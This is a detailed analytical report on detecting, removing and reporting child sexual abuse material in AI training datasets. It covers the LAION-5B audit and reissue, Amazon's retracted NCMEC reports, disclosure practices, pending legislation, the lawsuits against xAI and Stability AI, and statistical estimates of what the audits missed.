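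The published precision results are encouraging, but they come from online platforms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its predecessor while finding about as many abusive images. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive. At fal, a company that hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Another early user, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

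A dataset builder shouldn't expect 72% precision on a web scrape, because CSAM is probably much rarer there than among the uploads and outputs of an image generator. This is also why the Stanford team used its classifier late in the process. If earlier stages had produced 300,000 candidates, 1,000 of them illegal, a classifier with 85% recall and a false positive rate of one in a thousand would flag 850 illegal images and about 300 innocent ones, a precision of 74%. On billions of unselected images, its false flags would far outnumber the correct ones. Narrowing the search first helps less than this example suggests, because candidates chosen for their resemblance to CSAM are harder to tell apart from it.

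Older figures are less informative. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, cites a survey that put the accuracy of machine-learning detection at 70% to 85%. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all files classified correctly, is almost meaningless for material this rare, because a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.99% accurate on LAION-5B. *Detecting sexually explicit content* reported only how often its classifier wrongly flagged neutral pictures and adult pornography, because its authors felt they could not publish the other results on such sensitive data.

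François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive scores without access to the images. ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety tools, has begun an independent study of how accurate CSAM detection is. Rebecca Portnoff, who worked on the legal analysis by Kale and colleagues, is leading the study.

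Access to classifiers is getting easier. OpenAI offers its classifier free to organisations it approves, but ROOST says they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software has tools for both. A small team that builds datasets would still need people who could review the images lawfully and safely.

### Audits of other datasets

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and the file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered the collection since June 2019. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the Centre knows or suspects to be sexual abuse, exploitation or other harmful material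 involving minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims.

As a hotline, the Centre could match images and review them manually, without the long chain of intermediaries that Stanford needed. But it didn't search for abuse material that was new to it, so readers can infer little from the figure of 680 about images outside its records. The Centre's tally still came to roughly one picture in a thousand, compared with one suspected entry in 1.8 million in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because the Centre's categories are broader than Stanford's and its staff could inspect the pictures directly. Much of the difference probably comes from how the datasets were made. Someone who gathers nude pictures from the web without checking ages will collect far more CSAM per picture than a crawler that gathers everything.

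The discovery complicates the proxy method, which depends on nudity detectors. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had relied on the NudeNet classifier or model. Some researchers therefore relied on a collection that contained images of real victims, while thinking they were working with legal data or a tool built from it.

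A general audit of a scraped dataset, which doesn't look specifically for CSAM, can't establish whether the dataset contains any. In one such audit, the developers of Google's image generator Imagen examined LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Thiel cites their conclusion that the dataset was unfit for public use.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees, and that his team could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. Runway released one of the early models trained on LAION data. Its *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company now uses hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by language models to keep sexual content out of its training data, but outsiders can't repeat these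 checks because they don't have access to the dataset.

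## Removing the finds and reissuing a dataset

The clean-up with the fullest public record is LAION's revision of LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and reissued it as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. Deleting the illegal entries was easier than obtaining lists to match against or publishing the result without revealing which links LAION had deleted.

### From withdrawal to a list of matches

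LAION took down every copy of LAION-5B and its derivatives that it knew of and could reach. It also deleted its own data wherever it suspected links to CSAM, and urged other users of the dataset to delete or clean their copies. LAION later complained that it had learned of the Stanford audit from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. An earlier warning would not have affected the copies people had been making since 2022.

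LAION had stored hashes of the dataset's images, so it needed only lists of hashes to compare them with. The first hashes arrived from hotlines two months after the withdrawal, and the last arrived from Stanford in late April 2024, so much of the delay probably came from arranging access to the lists. LAION could then delete the matching rows without opening any suspect links.

The two hotlines provided 16.2 million hashes. The Canadian Centre's matched 1,129 entries and the IWF's matched 18. Expanding the IWF selection from 1.5 million hashes to 2.2 million raised the number of matching files only from 11 to 17 (the eighteenth match was a web address). Thiel then sent 3,114 hashes from the Stanford audit, and these matched 1,714 entries.

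The three counts add up to 2,861, but LAION reports a total of 2,236 links, presumably because many entries matched more than one list. The hotlines' lists can therefore account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236, or about half. LAION sensibly advises anyone who builds a dataset from the web to get such lists from hotlines, but without Stanford's earlier search, the lists would have missed about half of the links LAION removed.

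At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing. LAION doesn't explain why, but this step may have missed some of the images he suspected because websites had re-encoded them. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but the figure covers only material its partners already knew about.

LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they led to private information about children. The linked pictures were legal, so LAION could inspect them. It found private information in only some, but removed all the links to be safe. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the photographs it found, and says that details accompanying some of the photographs made the children easy to trace. It checked that the photographs it had reported were gone from the new version. But it had reviewed less than 0.0001%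 of the dataset (fewer than 6,000 entries), so the dataset probably contains many more such photographs.

LAION had previously taken a different approach. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts how someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because LAION did not host them.

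### Deleting legal images as a precaution

LAION made a second, much wider cut using each image's explicit-content score, to catch some of what the hashes had missed. It released two versions. For "research", it removed entries with both a very high score and a suspicious keyword in the text, based on terms that child-protection organisations had recommended. For "research-safe", it used a lower score threshold to remove most pornography, apparently regardless of the caption.

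| Cut | Entries removed | Share of LAION-5B | Entries removed per hash match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matches only | 2,236 | 0.00004% | 1 |
| Research version | about 65 million | 1.1% | about 29,000 |
| Research-safe version | about 176 million | 3.0% | about 79,000 |

Nearly everything LAION removed was therefore legal, as far as anyone knows. Even if the research version's cut included ten times as many illegal images as the hashes had matched, more than 99.9% of the 65 million entries would still be legal.

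LAION used the score because the great majority of the matches had high scores. Its result is better evidence than Stanford's similar finding, because LAION compared the hotlines' lists with its stored hashes whatever the score. However, Thiel had sent LAION hashes of 92 suspected images that scored below the limit LAION later chose for the research version. LAION could delete those by hash, but filtering by score would miss an unlisted image that scored as low. The research version also keeps an unlisted abuse image with a high score if its caption looks innocent. On safety grounds alone, research-safe is clearly the better choice, and LAION says it will filter all further derived datasets to that standard.

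Someone training a general image model still has about 5.5 billion entries to choose from, so the loss matters little to them. (LAION's exact total, 5,526,641,167, is lower than either cut would leave. LAION may also have dropped entries without a stored hash, since it promises that the new dataset contains only links it has checked, but it doesn't say that it did.) The loss matters more to researchers who study what the web contains, which may be why LAION kept a less heavily filtered version for them.

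### Cleaning old copies without exposing the links

The wider cut also avoided singling out the illegal links, a problem that had worried Thiel. Developers usually keep datasets in repositories that record every change. If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the old version with the new one and obtained a list of web addresses for CSAM, some of them still working. Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the project expecting only to find the images and remove them, but came to think that the datasets needed a much larger change, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children.

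When LAION made Re-LAION-5B, it removed the 2,236 links that matched a hash along with tens of millions of others, so comparing the versions doesn't show which of the deleted links had matched. LAION could therefore publish the new table openly enough for other people to use it for cleaning.

A laboratory that still has an old copy compares its entries with the new table and deletes every entry missing from the new table, along with its downloaded image. It doesn't need a hotline's list or a fresh download of the images, and it never learns which of its files were suspect. If a laboratory holds a million images drawn at random from LAION-5B, comparing them with the research version would remove about 11,000. On average, fewer than one of those would be a matched link, and about two such laboratories in three would have none. All of them would delete roughly the same number of files, so nobody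 could tell from the size of the deletion which of them had held illegal images.

This works only if the laboratory can still tell which image came from which entry. If someone has cropped and renamed the images and thrown away the addresses, the laboratory would have to match the images themselves against a hotline's list or delete the whole set.

The stored hashes also protect new downloads, which was their original purpose. LAION computed them after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker might slip false images into a dataset of links. The user's software computes the hash of each downloaded file and keeps the file only if the hash matches the stored one. This protects only users who run the check, and it also discards harmless images that a website has recompressed.

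LAION now asks anyone requesting either version to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, and it strongly advises against using the data in industry. The original dataset carried a warning against using it in deployed systems without careful study, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that companies trained commercial models on it anyway. The application form might discourage some companies, and it should also leave a record of who requested the data, which would help if LAION ever had to recall it.

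### Copies and derived datasets

Because LAION-5B consists of links, a picture automatically disappears from later downloads if a website deletes it. Schuhmann and colleagues had presented this as an advantage of link datasets, but neither these deletions nor LAION's own affect copies people already have. LAION has urged those people to clean their copies, but it can't make them.

Copies of the table also survived. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) describes how the organisation searched Hugging Face after LAION had withdrawn its datasets and found what appeared to be LAION-5B under another user's account. Hugging Face disabled access after Thorn reported it, so the removal depended on an outside organisation deciding to search for copies.

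Derived datasets are harder to trace because they have their own names and often their own publishers. One of the most important is LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of images that a model had rated as attractive. Stability AI researchers used it to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers still use it widely to train image generators. It is unclear how many use a cleaned copy. Some researchers have moved to the reissue. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, presents a set of 19 million new captions built on it.

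Removing illegal images from a derived dataset can also leave them in its source. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes PixelProse, a collection of images with detailed captions that took part of its data from CommonPool, the raw web collection behind DataComp. The paper reports that a PhotoDNA check of a sample from CommonPool found 92 matches, which were all removed from PixelProse. This did not remove them from CommonPool or from other datasets that draw on it.

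*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) discusses PLIP, a medical model trained partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B that its developers hadn't rigorously checked for CSAM. The paper describes this as a significant risk. That seems overstated for PLIP, since even a random sample of 32,000 entries would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the 2,236 matched links, and a selection of pathology images should be safer still. But the paper's recommendation that developers record which data went into which model is sound, because without such records a model's users can't know that a dataset's withdrawal affects them.

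### Models trained before the clean-up

Deleting an image from a dataset doesn't alter a model already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models. When LAION reissued the dataset, he praised the improvements but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", ABC News reports in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

He was thinking mainly of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway released in October 2022 using computing power paid for by Stability AI. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and alter its parameters. Two years later, Thorn said it was still the most popular base model among offenders. Thorn wants hosting sites to remove any model trained on CSAM and restore it only after someone has rebuilt it from data without CSAM.

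Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained on Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford audit. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), the AI safety specialists David Evan Harris and David Willner write that it was downloaded more than six million times in one month, more than any other image generator on the site. When they asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, a spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer variant.

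Runway took the model down on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's reissue and some days after Harris had contacted the company. Runway said it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, and didn't mention CSAM. Harris and Willner believed their questions had prompted the removal. The timing makes this plausible, but Runway never confirmed it. Stability AI told them it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5, and had trained later models on filtered data.

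Other sites kept the model. Civitai, which hosts image models made by its users, told Harris and Willner that it didn't know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By then the Stanford audit had been public for eight months. Later that year, Thorn found no sign that either Civitai or the code-sharing site GitHub had acted.

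The removal from Hugging Face didn't last either, because a volunteer group had put a copy back by 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway withdrew its version. Hugging Face has since shown 2.36 million downloads for that copy. The site normally counts downloads over the past month, so demand may have fallen by more than half since Runway's version disappeared. Newer and better models probably explain part of the fall, and automated systems account for some downloads in both periods.

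Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 completely would still leave the models based on it in circulation. Thiel estimated in 2023 that there were probably thousands of them. According to Thorn, the ones offenders use most are versions that hobbyists and informal groups have trained further on adult pornography. No company is responsible for maintaining these versions, and hosting sites cannot remove copies from private computers. Midjourney's image generator also drew on LAION data, according to ABC News, but its weights are closed. Because the company keeps its models on its own servers, it could replace an affected one for every user at once, though outsiders would have to take its word for what data the replacement was trained on.

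## Reporting finds and showing that data was checked

Deleting an illegal image from training data doesn't remove it from the web. To get it taken down, the developer has to tell a hotline where the crawler found it. American companies report to the CyberTipline run by NCMEC, which makes the reports available to the police and asks website hosts to remove the material. Amazon has filed far more reports about training data than any other company, almost 1.1 million in 2025, but it later concluded that 99.6% of them were false positives.

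### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans data from the public web before it trains its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. In 2025 it used an automated tool to compare the files with hashes of known CSAM. Before training began, the company removed everything the tool flagged. It also reported all of it to NCMEC without first having a person check the matches. About 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", which Amazon had obtained from outside sources. Amazon told Bloomberg, whose investigation The Star also published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, that it had set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that many of the matches were therefore false.

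NCMEC could do nothing with the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. They didn't include the file or its hash, so NCMEC couldn't check the matches itself. It didn't learn until January 2026 that many of the matches were false.

Amazon's two explanations for the missing information differ on whether it never received the information or chose not to keep it. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said that when it set up this reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that it wouldn't have enough information for actionable reports because the data came from third parties. It said it kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its others. But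 according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC told Congress that an Amazon representative had described systems "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information about the underlying content".

The second account fits later events better. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked Amazon and seven other companies to explain their reporting. Amazon (2026) replied two weeks later that people had now reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items as CSAM. It said it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports and sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed items. So Amazon could still examine the files and trace at least some of them to a website.

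Only about one report in 251 was correct. According to Amazon's transparency report, these reports made up 98% of those that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed in 2025, but only 17% of the ones they confirmed. Amazon already had a better procedure at Amazon Photos, its storage service for customers, where human reviewers verify matches. Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images that year.

A loose threshold makes sense for removal but not for unreviewed reports, because each false report can waste the time of a hotline or a police force. Amazon made the mistake of using the same matches for both purposes. By August 2026, however, its staff were reviewing matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included the source address, the file, its name and some context, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

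American companies have a reason to report too much. As Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out, a company that misses something risks severe damage in the criminal courts and to its reputation. That might explain why Amazon sent doubtful matches, but not why it left out the files or why NCMEC had to wait more than a year to hear that many of the matches were false.

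### How the public misread the figures

In July 2025, the New York Times ran a story headlined "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Its main evidence was that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. (A letter from Grassley (2026), citing NCMEC's testimony to the Senate, puts the half-year figure at 440,419.) Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and Amazon says none of them concerned an AI-generated image. Nobody outside Amazon and NCMEC knew what those reports were until six months after the story ran.

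In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to the CyberTipline's reporting form. She had interviewed NCMEC and technology companies about the form the year before. The form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it because its model produced CSAM, because a user asked for some, because a user uploaded a known abuse image, or because the company found such an image in its training data. A free-text box lets the company explain, but a company that files hundreds of thousands of automated reports may leave it empty.

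The New York Times published a correction the next day, Techdirt reports, but only to say that the total included attempts to create material as well as finished images. Pfefferkorn found the mistake repeated soon afterward in the press release for a Senate bill meant to keep CSAM out of AI models. The bill's supporters were citing the reports as evidence of a flood of generated images, when most of them came from a company doing the kind of screening the supporters wanted.

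Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox inconsistently, while Amazon could have cleared up the matter in a sentence or two. NCMEC replied that modernising its reporting systems was at an early stage and would take several years, and that even a better form would depend on what companies chose to enter. Both points are fair, but adding a second checkbox for training data shouldn't have to wait for a new system.

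NCMEC has since published a breakdown of its AI-related reports for 2025. It first appeared in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), on 31 March, and NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the same figures:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
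| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | more than 133,000 |

NCMEC gives a total of 1.5 million reports, which leaves about 400,000 from everyone except Amazon. But the categories add up to only about 330,000, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference.

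Pfefferkorn concluded from the Bloomberg story that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The breakdown supports her in part, since only about 7,000 reports clearly involve users who made or had such material. But NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 that way. So the companies' labels greatly understate the number of generated files, even though Amazon's use of the checkbox made the number of AI-related reports look far too high. Pfefferkorn also took the episode as a sign that Amazon's models don't generate much CSAM. Amazon says it knows of no case where they have, but scans of training data aren't evidence either way.

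The 12,000 reports from other companies are also hard to reconcile with NCMEC's statement to Bloomberg in January that Amazon's peers had collectively made "a handful". The 12,000 is far below the million reports Amazon originally made, but almost three times the number that Amazon confirmed. NCMEC doesn't say how many of the 12,000 anyone has checked.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still includes Amazon's reports in the misleading total of 1.5 million. It explains that they came from training data and weren't actionable, but doesn't mention that Amazon retracted nearly all of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* gives a better figure for the year, which appears to leave out Amazon's reports.

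### What a useful report contains

A report about a scraped file needs different information from a report about a user. NCMEC names a company as a poor reporter if at least half of its reports have no location for a suspect or a child. It named xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, for 2025 because more than 90% of xAI's reports had too little information about the user. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, wrote in a letter to Grassley that the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by January 2026 and now includes names, email addresses and IP addresses where it has them.

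A developer that scraped an image from the web has no user to identify, but it can supply the address where its crawler found the image, which NCMEC can use to contact the host. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the material came down after 2.6 days on average. NCMEC can't send such a notice if the report has no address, even if the match is certain.

The report should also give the date of the crawl, because the page may have changed since. It should include the file, or at least its hash and the list entry it matched, so that NCMEC can check the match. Pfefferkorn notes that the CyberTipline's system has no field for a perceptual hash or the identifier of a PhotoDNA match, so for now a company would have to put these in the free text. The company should also say that the file came from training data and whether a person has confirmed the match. If it bought the data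 from a supplier that had discarded the addresses, it can at least name the supplier.

### What a useful public statement contains

Members of the public can't examine the files, so a public statement has to let them judge how thorough the check was. Amazon's disclosures for 2025 give only some of the necessary facts:

| Fact | Why readers need it | What Amazon has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | CSAM is much commoner in some sources than in others | The public web, with no sites or suppliers named |
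| Method | Exact hashes miss altered copies, and loose matching flags harmless files | Hash matching with an "over-inclusive" threshold |
| List and version | Lists differ in size and grow every year | A database of known CSAM, not named |
| Date of the check | Hotlines may have added relevant files since | During 2025 |
| Files checked | The number of finds means little without it | "Billions" |
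| Files flagged | It shows how much the developer removed | 1,098,047 |
| Files confirmed | It shows how many flags were correct | 4,376, or 0.4% |

The vaguest of these is the number of files checked. About one file in 457,000 was confirmed CSAM if Amazon scanned two billion, or one in two million if it scanned nine billion. The Stanford audit's figure for suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, one in 1.8 million, lies between the two, so we can't tell whether Amazon's data was cleaner. Amazon could publish the exact number of files without helping anyone evade its scanner. The exact threshold is more sensitive, and a company might reasonably show it only to a hotline or an outside auditor.

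Amazon's competitors told Bloomberg much less. Google and OpenAI said they had scanned their training data, found potential CSAM and reported it. Meta said it searched its data but wouldn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it hadn't reported any such material from its training data. A developer might find nothing because its data is clean, because most of the data is text, or because it searched with a short list and a strict threshold. Outsiders can't tell which without the other facts in the table.

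The best public example is still LAION's account of how it cleaned LAION-5B. LAION broke down its matches by the organisation that supplied the hashes, so outsiders can see how much the choice of hash list mattered. A commercial developer could publish the same kind of account without releasing its dataset.

### Promises and legal duties

The industry's main promise is the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse, which Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human launched in April 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the first companies to sign. They promised to detect and remove CSAM in their training data and to report any confirmed CSAM to the authorities. Amazon did the scanning and removal it had promised, but sent NCMEC a great deal of material that nobody had confirmed was CSAM.

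The signatories also agreed to publish their progress, and Amazon does this in its annual transparency report. In its report for 2024, Amazon had already said that it scanned its training data for known CSAM and reported what it found. But the principles are voluntary. They don't specify which lists a company should use or how many illegal files it may miss, so two companies could both claim to follow them after checks of very different quality.

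US law requires a company to report CSAM when it becomes aware of it, but doesn't require it to search. The law also doesn't specify what a report must include, as NCMEC acknowledges in a passage that Grassley quotes. This gives companies an incentive not to search. Amazon scanned billions of files, and NCMEC listed it as a poor reporter and it became a subject of a Senate inquiry. A developer that never scanned its data would have had nothing to report and would have escaped notice.

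The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill now before Congress, would address some of this. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped datasets. NCMEC and the Department of Justice would help write it. Senator Cornyn's office says in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that the bill is meant to "encourage" developers to screen their data.

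In return, nobody could sue developers who followed the framework over how they detected, removed or reported CSAM, unless they had acted with gross negligence, recklessness, malice or intentional misconduct. This protection seems to cover only the screening. A victim could probably still sue a developer for training on an image that the screening missed, though the courts would have to settle that.

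The bill would have helped with Amazon's reports if the framework had specified what a report about training data should contain. It would do less for independent auditors. It protects people who build commercially available AI systems or specialise in collecting and preparing training data. LAION would probably qualify as a collector, but a university team that audits someone else's dataset probably wouldn't. The bill also covers only data gathered with crawlers or scraping tools, so a company that trains on posts from its own social network might fall outside it.

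Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the bill on 22 July 2025. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee as the latest action. The only enacted law in the August tracker of selected federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns the removal of intimate images from online platforms. If Congress doesn't pass the PROACTIV bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

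The European Union's AI Act already requires some disclosure. The provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission's template for the summary requires a general description of what the provider did to avoid or remove illegal content. A provider can do this by naming hash matching and classifiers, without saying how many files they flagged. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models has a more detailed form, which mentions methods for detecting CSAM. Providers who sign the code fill in that part for regulators, who can request it, but don't have to publish it.

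### The lawsuit against xAI

A lawsuit in California may force xAI to disclose more than any of these rules would. On 26 August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action against the company. Images of her abuse have circulated since at least the early 2000s, and a federal programme notifies her when they turn up in an investigation. She alleges that xAI trained Grok's image and video tools on CSAM, including images of her, and that Grok has since generated new abuse images of her and other victims, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026) and Tech Times UK. Her lawyers say the class has thousands of members. They want damages and an order that would bar xAI from generating or holding such material and require it to destroy what Grok has already created.

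The argument about training data, as the press has described it, is mostly indirect. xAI's terms treat public posts on the social network X as training material by default, people have posted CSAM on X, and so Grok has probably learned from some of it. This is plausible, but the terms show only what xAI may use, not which posts it did use or what it filtered out first. The complaint makes the same argument about Grok's own outputs, which the terms also treat as training material. If xAI does train on them without effective screening, an abuse image that Grok generated could influence later versions of the model even after the original post was deleted.

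According to the complaint, well-known hashes of Doe's images have also shown up in deepfakes made with Grok. That would be serious, but it may not be evidence that Grok was trained on the images. A newly generated picture would not have the same cryptographic hash as an old photograph. A perceptual hash might match if a user had uploaded the photograph and asked Grok to alter it slightly, which Grok could do even if the photograph was not in its training data.

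xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the lawsuit. Elon Musk, who owns the company, had written in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, and he blamed users for what it produced. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, the first case of its kind, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. Musk's statement and the July lawsuit are both about Grok's output. Fernández's letter to Grassley in April is about the users xAI reports and how it monitors their conversations with Grok, and doesn't mention screening of training data.

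The complaint is the latest step reported in the press, so xAI has yet to respond publicly to the claim about training. If the case reaches the stage where both sides must exchange evidence, the plaintiffs could ask for xAI's screening records. Hotlines already hold hashes of many of Doe's images. If xAI kept hashes of its training files, an authorised organisation could compare the two sets without anyone viewing the images. A match would be strong evidence for Doe, but finding no match would be weaker evidence for xAI, because copies on X may have different hashes from those on the lists.

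In July 2026, plaintiffs made a similar allegation against Stability AI when they added it to an earlier class action against xAI. In that suit, young people say that men they knew used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into CSAM, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers*. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that Stability AI's open-weight models were trained on CSAM and became the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. These plaintiffs can cite the Stanford audit of LAION-5B as public evidence, at least for early versions of Stable Diffusion, while Doe has no comparable audit of Grok's training data.

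## Estimating what an audit missed and what it wrongly flagged

Nobody can calculate the recall of a real audit, because nobody knows how many illegal files are in LAION-5B or any other dataset of that size. 404 Media quotes four reasons Thiel gave for calling his total of 3,226 suspected entries an undercount: incomplete lists, dead links, no access to the images LAION originally downloaded, and unreliable classifiers for explicit content.

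A simple correction is possible only for the dead links, which made up about 30% of the addresses Thiel's team checked. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, the total would be about 43% higher than the number found through live links. Thiel told Hendrix that the true total was perhaps 30% to 50% larger than what his team could analyse, and that he expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than most pictures. His "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found, but he didn't explain how he got that range. If he meant the 3,226 suspected entries, the total would be about 6,500 to 16,000.

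### LAION's upper bound

By contrast, after removing 2,236 matched links, LAION wrote that its research supported a total of one to two thousand "and not larger", and that it refuted claims of many thousands. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but is inconsistent about what it covers. In one passage it covers the links that LAION's partner organisations knew about in July 2024, and in another it covers all links to suspected CSAM in the original LAION-5B.

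The narrower claim is nearly right. Some of the matched links have probably stopped working, so at most 2,236 of them can still lead to a listed file. But that maximum applies only to exact copies of files on the lists.

LAION's own figures undermine the broader claim that 2,236 is an upper bound. By the end of March 2024, the two hotlines' lists had produced at most 1,147 matches, and LAION could have called that number an upper bound by the same reasoning. A month later, Stanford's hashes nearly doubled the number of matches. Stanford had also already reported 3,226 suspected entries. At least 990 of those would have to be false positives for LAION's claim to hold, and LAION offers no evidence that they were.

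Nobody knows how many altered copies LAION's method missed, but exact hashes of web images go out of date quickly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared the original 2018 files of the Conceptual Captions dataset with a new download from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash, so exact hashes would have recognised just 38% of the images still online. LAION's recall could have been lower or higher than this. Hotlines often get their copies from other websites, which makes an exact match less likely, but they may also hold several versions of a widely shared picture, which makes a match more likely.

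LAION also argued that about 1,228 of its matched links were very likely dead. It got this number by subtracting the 1,008 entries that outside organisations had confirmed for Stanford from its own total of 2,236. But a link can go unconfirmed for reasons other than being dead, and older downloads may still contain files from dead links.

### An estimate from two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, tagging and releasing some animals, then counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with overlapping lists of patients, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains. Suppose two people search an archive of bird photographs separately. One finds 60 herons and the other finds 50, including 30 that the first person found. The second person has found half of the first person's herons. If they also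 found half of all the herons, the archive contains about 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 50 ÷ 30.

LAION's figures allow a similar calculation, though only as an illustration. LAION didn't publish the overlap between the Canadian Centre's 1,129 matches and Stanford's 1,714, but its total of 2,236 implies an overlap of 607 if those two sets included all 18 of the IWF's entries, and 625 if they included none. Multiplying 1,129 by 1,714 and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 3,100 to 3,200 entries. By that estimate, LAION removed a little over 70% and missed about 900.

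The method assumes that a file on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Nobody can test this assumption directly, according to earlier research cited in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway. If the same files tend to end up on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In Norway, for example, a doctor who knows that the police are treating a death as work-related may be more likely to record it that way too.

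Something similar probably happened here. Stanford sent many of its finds to the Canadian Centre for confirmation months before the Centre gave LAION its hashes, so the Centre may have added some of them to its list in the meantime. Widely shared images are also more likely to be on both lists. The estimate of 3,100 to 3,200 is therefore probably too low.

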